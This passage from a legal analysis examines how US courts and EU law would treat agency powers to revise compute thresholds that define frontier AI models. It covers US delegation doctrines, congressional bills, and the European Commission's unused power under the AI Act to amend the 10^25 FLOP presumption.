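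- Kagan and Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought that ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough.
- Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented. They would not have applied the doctrine to foreign affairs, and thought that Congress had clearly authorised the tariffs anyway.

The doctrine therefore lacked majority support in that case. A developer challenging an AI regulation could still hope for six votes to apply it, because the three dissenters objected to using it in foreign affairs but have applied it to domestic regulation. The justices who accept the doctrine also disagree about how it works. Gorsuch treats it as a rule that protects Congress's power by requiring a clear statement, while Barrett sees it as common sense about how Congress normally delegates.

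The government might reply that AI is a matter of national security. Kavanaugh noted in *Consumers' Research* that the Court had never applied the doctrine in that area. The government's argument is plausible for a law about biological weapons and cyberattacks. But the duties would fall mainly on American companies doing business at home, and in *Learning Resources* three justices applied the doctrine even to a law about foreign emergencies.

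The legal risk is greatest when an agency changes the kind of test it uses. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a hypothetical federal licensing law that copies the wording of Executive Order 14110 and lets the Commerce Department's export control bureau define and update the "technical conditions" that make a model a frontier model. In this scenario, the bureau uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability test to cover a new kind of AI that reaches the most advanced abilities with little training compute. A court inclined against regulation might hold that Congress had not clearly authorised a larger licensing scheme based on less objective criteria.

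The bureau would have a good argument that a change of method was foreseeable, because Congress chose broad words and told it to keep them up to date. But after ten years of reliance on compute, developers could argue that "technical conditions" meant measurable inputs such as operations or parameters, not a model's abilities.

### Four model clauses

In August 2026 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, proposed replacing compute thresholds with a definition based on dangerous capabilities. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado called on Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, write the definition. CAISI would consult industry and update it regularly.

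The table compares that idea with three other clauses, on the assumption that each one is part of a federal law that requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

| What the agency may do | Intelligible principle | *Loper Bright* | Major questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the number, with no stated aim | Probably valid if the rest of the law supplies an aim | Safe for the number only | Some risk if the change is very large |
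| Revise only the number, with a purpose and factors | Valid | Safe for the number only | Low risk |
| Set any "technical conditions" | Valid if the law has a clear purpose | Safe across a wide range | High risk if the agency changes the kind of test |
| Replace compute with a capability test | Valid if the law names the dangerous capabilities | Safe if the law says "replace" | Low to moderate risk |

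The bare power to update the threshold looks most like one of the statutes the Supreme Court struck down in 1935. The law in *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* let the president ban shipments of oil produced above state quotas without saying when or why. But judges try to read a statute in a way that keeps it constitutional. If the law defines catastrophic harm elsewhere, a court would probably hold that the threshold must serve to prevent that harm, much as four justices in *Gundy* found a limit in the rest of that law. The agency would then be bound by the aim the court chose. If it had raised the threshold to spare smaller developers, for instance, it might learn afterwards that it could consider only danger.

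Adding a purpose and factors removes that uncertainty and makes the second clause the safest of the four. The final version of SB 1047 took this approach. The drawback is that the agency can't do much about a dangerous model that needs very little compute, because a threshold low enough to cover it would also cover a great many harmless models.

The "technical conditions" clause gives the agency the most freedom and is the most open to challenge in court. It would be easiest to defend if the agency kept to compute or similar measures. Congress could reduce the risk by listing capability tests among the conditions the agency may use, so that the agency would not have to rely on a general phrase to make a change as large as moving from compute to capability tests.

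A capability clause authorises the change from the start, so it avoids most of the problem in the licensing example. But the agency would still have to choose the abilities, the tests and the pass mark. If the law refers only to "dangerous capabilities", those choices are close to policymaking, and the clause might fail Gorsuch's test. If the law names help with biological weapons or cyberattacks and sets a limit on how much help is acceptable, the agency's work looks more like fact-finding.

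Capability tests raise a separate problem of fair notice. If a duty applied before a developer had a trained model to test, the developer could break the law with no reliable way to know that the duty applied. It could then argue that the rule was too vague to enforce, an objection that Gorsuch considers closely related to nondelegation. Applying the duty only after testing would mostly solve this problem, but the law would then not regulate training itself.

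### The Great American AI Act and its rivals

The main House proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, appears to give no agency the power to update its compute threshold. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on 4 June 2026. It was a 269-page discussion draft meant to gather comments before they introduced a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Maldonado reports that it defines a frontier model using the same threshold as California, 10^26 operations.

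The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists "frontier model" among the terms that section 101 defines, and describes no power for any agency to revise the definition. CAISI would write voluntary standards, evaluate AI systems and license the private auditors who check large developers, but none of these tasks includes changing who is covered. Unless the draft's text expressly grants that power, CAISI would have little chance after *Loper Bright* of persuading a court that it could change the 10^26 threshold.

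According to the summary, the draft's three-year limit applies to Section 121, which would override state and local laws that specifically target the development of AI models. After three years, states could enforce such laws again, but the federal threshold would stay the same. The expiry might still prompt an update, because developers who wanted to keep the override would have to ask Congress for a new statute, and Congress could revise the threshold in the same bill.

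On 23 July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, among its cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size.

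It competes with dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI that members of both chambers had introduced by mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none had reached the House floor. As of early December 2026, sponsors have less than a month left before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

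## The European Commission's power to amend the 10^25 FLOP presumption

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, already has the kind of binding power that SB 1047 would have created in California. Under the AI Act, the Commission must amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold when technological change makes that necessary. A court would very probably uphold this power, but by early December 2026 the Commission appeared not to have used it.

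### How Article 51 classifies models

The AI Act imposes extra duties on providers, the companies that put a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" on the EU market. They must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

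A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the European Commission's *Recital 111* page defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Training compute is only evidence of these capabilities. Under the consolidated text on the Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

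A provider can contest that presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It may do so when it notifies the Commission, which it must do within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so contesting the presumption doesn't suspend them.

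The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which, according to Prighter's *Annex XIII* page, include the number of parameters, training data, compute, types of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

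In California, New York and Illinois, by contrast, the compute threshold alone determines which models the law covers. If a developer used 5 × 10^24 FLOP in total to distil a leading model into a smaller one with nearly all of its abilities, the Commission could designate the smaller model, but the states could not. A provider whose large training run produced a mediocre model could ask the Commission for an exemption, which the state laws don't offer. An outdated threshold therefore does less harm in the EU. But the Commission has to make these corrections one model at a time, and a provider seeking an exemption has to prepare a case.

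### What the Commission may change

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds when necessary for them to reflect the state of the art. Delegated acts supplement or amend non-essential parts of an EU law, using a power that the law gives the Commission. The Commission must also use them to supplement the Act's benchmarks and indicators. Article 51(3) lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments.

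The definition of high-impact capabilities suggests that the threshold should rise. Legislators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. With frontier training compute growing about fivefold a year, keeping the threshold at the same distance from the frontier three years later would mean setting it at

10^25 × 5^3 = 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP

If the aim were instead to cover every model as capable as one trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2023, the threshold would now have to fall to about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP at Patel and Han's rate of efficiency gain, or 10^22 at Ho's central rate. The Commission has adopted the first aim. Its question-and-answer page, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, describes updates as a way to keep singling out the most advanced models.

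This aim leaves a gap because a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon is just as dangerous after better models appear, even though it no longer matches the most advanced ones. If the threshold rose above that model's training compute, the Commission could designate it only by showing that its capabilities or impact were still equivalent to those of the most advanced models, for instance because very many businesses used it.

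The Commission can more easily change a lower compute figure, which helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set that figure at 10^23 FLOP, combined with an ability to generate language, images or video. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the Commission can revise them without asking Parliament or national governments, but it cannot change the 10^25 threshold that way.

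Article 97 sets the conditions for a delegated act, listed in their current form in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*:

- The power lasts five years from 1 August 2024. It renews automatically for another five unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, opposes this at least three months before the end.
- The Commission must consult experts from every member state before it adopts the act.
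- The act takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three.
- Either can revoke the power at any time, but acts already in force remain valid.

Parliament can block a new threshold by a majority of all its members, and the member governments can block one if at least 20 of the 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, object. Congress could not copy this arrangement, because in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber of Congress veto an executive decision.

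The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It added two unrelated powers to Article 97 but kept the Commission's power over the compute threshold and the original five-year term for that power. It also left Article 51 and the 10^25 figure unchanged.

### Is the number an essential element?

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union limits the power that EU laws can delegate to the Commission. A law may let the Commission supplement or amend only its "non-essential elements", and must explicitly define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. These limits are stricter on paper than the intelligible principle that US courts require.

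The AI Act meets the requirement to define the Commission's power. The objective is to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art. Article 51(3) sets the power's content and scope, and Article 97 sets its duration. In *Czech Republic v Commission* (2017), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a law must also set the limits of the power clearly enough for judges to review its use against objective criteria. "State of the art" is a loose phrase, but judges could compare a new threshold with the compute used to train the leading models.

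It is harder to say whether the number is essential. The leading case is *Parliament v Council* (C-355/10), from 2012. Legislators had let the Council add border surveillance measures to the EU's border code. The Council used this power to adopt rules that let border guards at sea stop, board and search ships and take the people on board to a country outside the EU. The Court annulled the rules because granting such powers meant weighing conflicting interests, which is a political choice for the legislature, and because the powers interfered seriously with fundamental rights. The Court also held that judges must decide what is essential on objective grounds, so legislators can't settle the question just by applying a label.

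A challenger would say that moving the threshold is a political choice of this kind, because it determines which companies face costly duties and large fines. It therefore affects their freedom to conduct a business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. Governments that want to help local developers favour a higher number, while people worried about dangerous models may favour a lower one. The figures above vary widely with the aim, from 10^22 to 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP.

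A dispute about car emissions gives the challenger some support. EU legislators had limited nitrogen oxides from new diesel cars to 80 milligrams per kilometre. For a new road test, the Commission at first allowed 2.1 times as much, or 168 milligrams. In 2018 the General Court, the EU's lower court, ruled for Paris, Brussels and Madrid, holding that the limit was an essential element that the Commission could not relax. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside in 2022 because the cities had no right to sue, so it did not decide whether the limit was essential.

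The Commission would reply that legislators made the political choice when they defined high-impact capabilities. The 80-milligram limit was the standard cars had to meet, whereas 10^25 FLOP is only a sign that a model may meet the Act's standard. A provider can rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. Recital 111 also calls the number an "initial threshold" and says it should change over time. A recital can't make an essential element non-essential, but this one is evidence that legislators saw the figure as provisional.

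The best precedent for the Commission is another *Parliament v Council* case (C-363/14), decided in 2015. The Council had added countries to a list of those with which Europol, the EU's police agency, could make agreements. These agreements could lead to transfers of personal data, so the additions mattered for fundamental rights. The Court still upheld them because legislators had already decided that Europol could make agreements with foreign countries and had set the conditions. A new compute threshold would similarly apply an existing policy to a different set of models.

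The Commission has the better argument as long as it uses the threshold to track the most advanced models. Its argument would be weaker if it changed the capability standard itself. Article 51(3) refers to thresholds "listed in paragraphs 1 and 2", but paragraph 1 contains no number, only the requirement of high-impact capabilities and the alternative of designation. If the Commission relied on this wording to rewrite the capability requirement, it would probably be changing an essential element.

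The Commission could also lose in court if the new number had little to do with capabilities. *Dyson v Commission* (2017) concerned energy labels for vacuum cleaners. Legislators wanted the labels to show energy consumption during use, but the Commission's method tested the machines with empty dust containers. The Court of Justice held that consumption during use was an essential element of the law, and the General Court annulled the labelling rules in 2018. Challengers could raise a similar objection if the Commission tried to spare European companies by setting the threshold so high that it missed some of the most advanced models.

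Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend thresholds and supplement benchmarks. In *Parliament v Commission* (C-286/14), from 2016, the Court of Justice distinguished a power to amend a law, which allows changes to its text, from a power to supplement it, which allows only additional rules in a separate act. The Commission could therefore add a capability benchmark alongside the compute threshold with little legal risk, but replacing the threshold with capability tests would be harder to defend.

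If a court annulled a new threshold, the 10^25 FLOP presumption would normally apply again, and the rest of the law would stay in force.

### The review so far

In 2025 France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief national governments on 18 September 2025 and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of EU digital law.

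*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. An act on enforcing the rules for general-purpose models came first on the list. Two months later, the Commission still had not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). By then, experts and EU governments had urged one, and observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months.

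In June the Commission appointed 60 experts, including Bengio, to a scientific panel whose tasks include advising on how to classify models. The Commission lists compute measurement among the panel's areas of expertise. The panel discussed model evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons and loss of control on 23 November, but the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* does not mention the threshold. The Commission does not appear to have published a delegated act, a consultation or any panel advice on the threshold since April.

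The Commission appears to have given no public reason for the delay. It wanted to keep the threshold out of the simplification package, which would explain why the Digital Omnibus did not change the number, but not why the Commission has adopted no separate act. It may have been waiting for its Joint Research Centre's research on classification, or it may have prioritized enforcement. The procedure is fairly quick. The Commission usually publishes a draft delegated act for four weeks of public comment, so with the three-month objection period, a new threshold could take effect about four months after a draft appeared, or seven if Parliament or the Council asked for more time.

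Forcing the Commission to update the threshold would be difficult. Parliament, the Council or a member state can sue it for failing to do something that EU law requires. Sweden won such a case in 2015, after the Commission missed a 2013 deadline for delegated acts on chemicals that disrupt hormones. But the law on those chemicals set a date, whereas Article 51(3) requires an update only "when necessary". The Commission could answer that the threshold is still adequate because providers can contest the presumption, or that it needs more evidence before choosing a new number.

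Under the AI Act, the Commission doesn't have to explain a decision to leave the threshold unchanged. Its first report on the delegated powers is not due until around 1 November 2028, almost five years after legislators agreed on 10^25 FLOP. SB 1047, by contrast, would have required a decision on the threshold every year.
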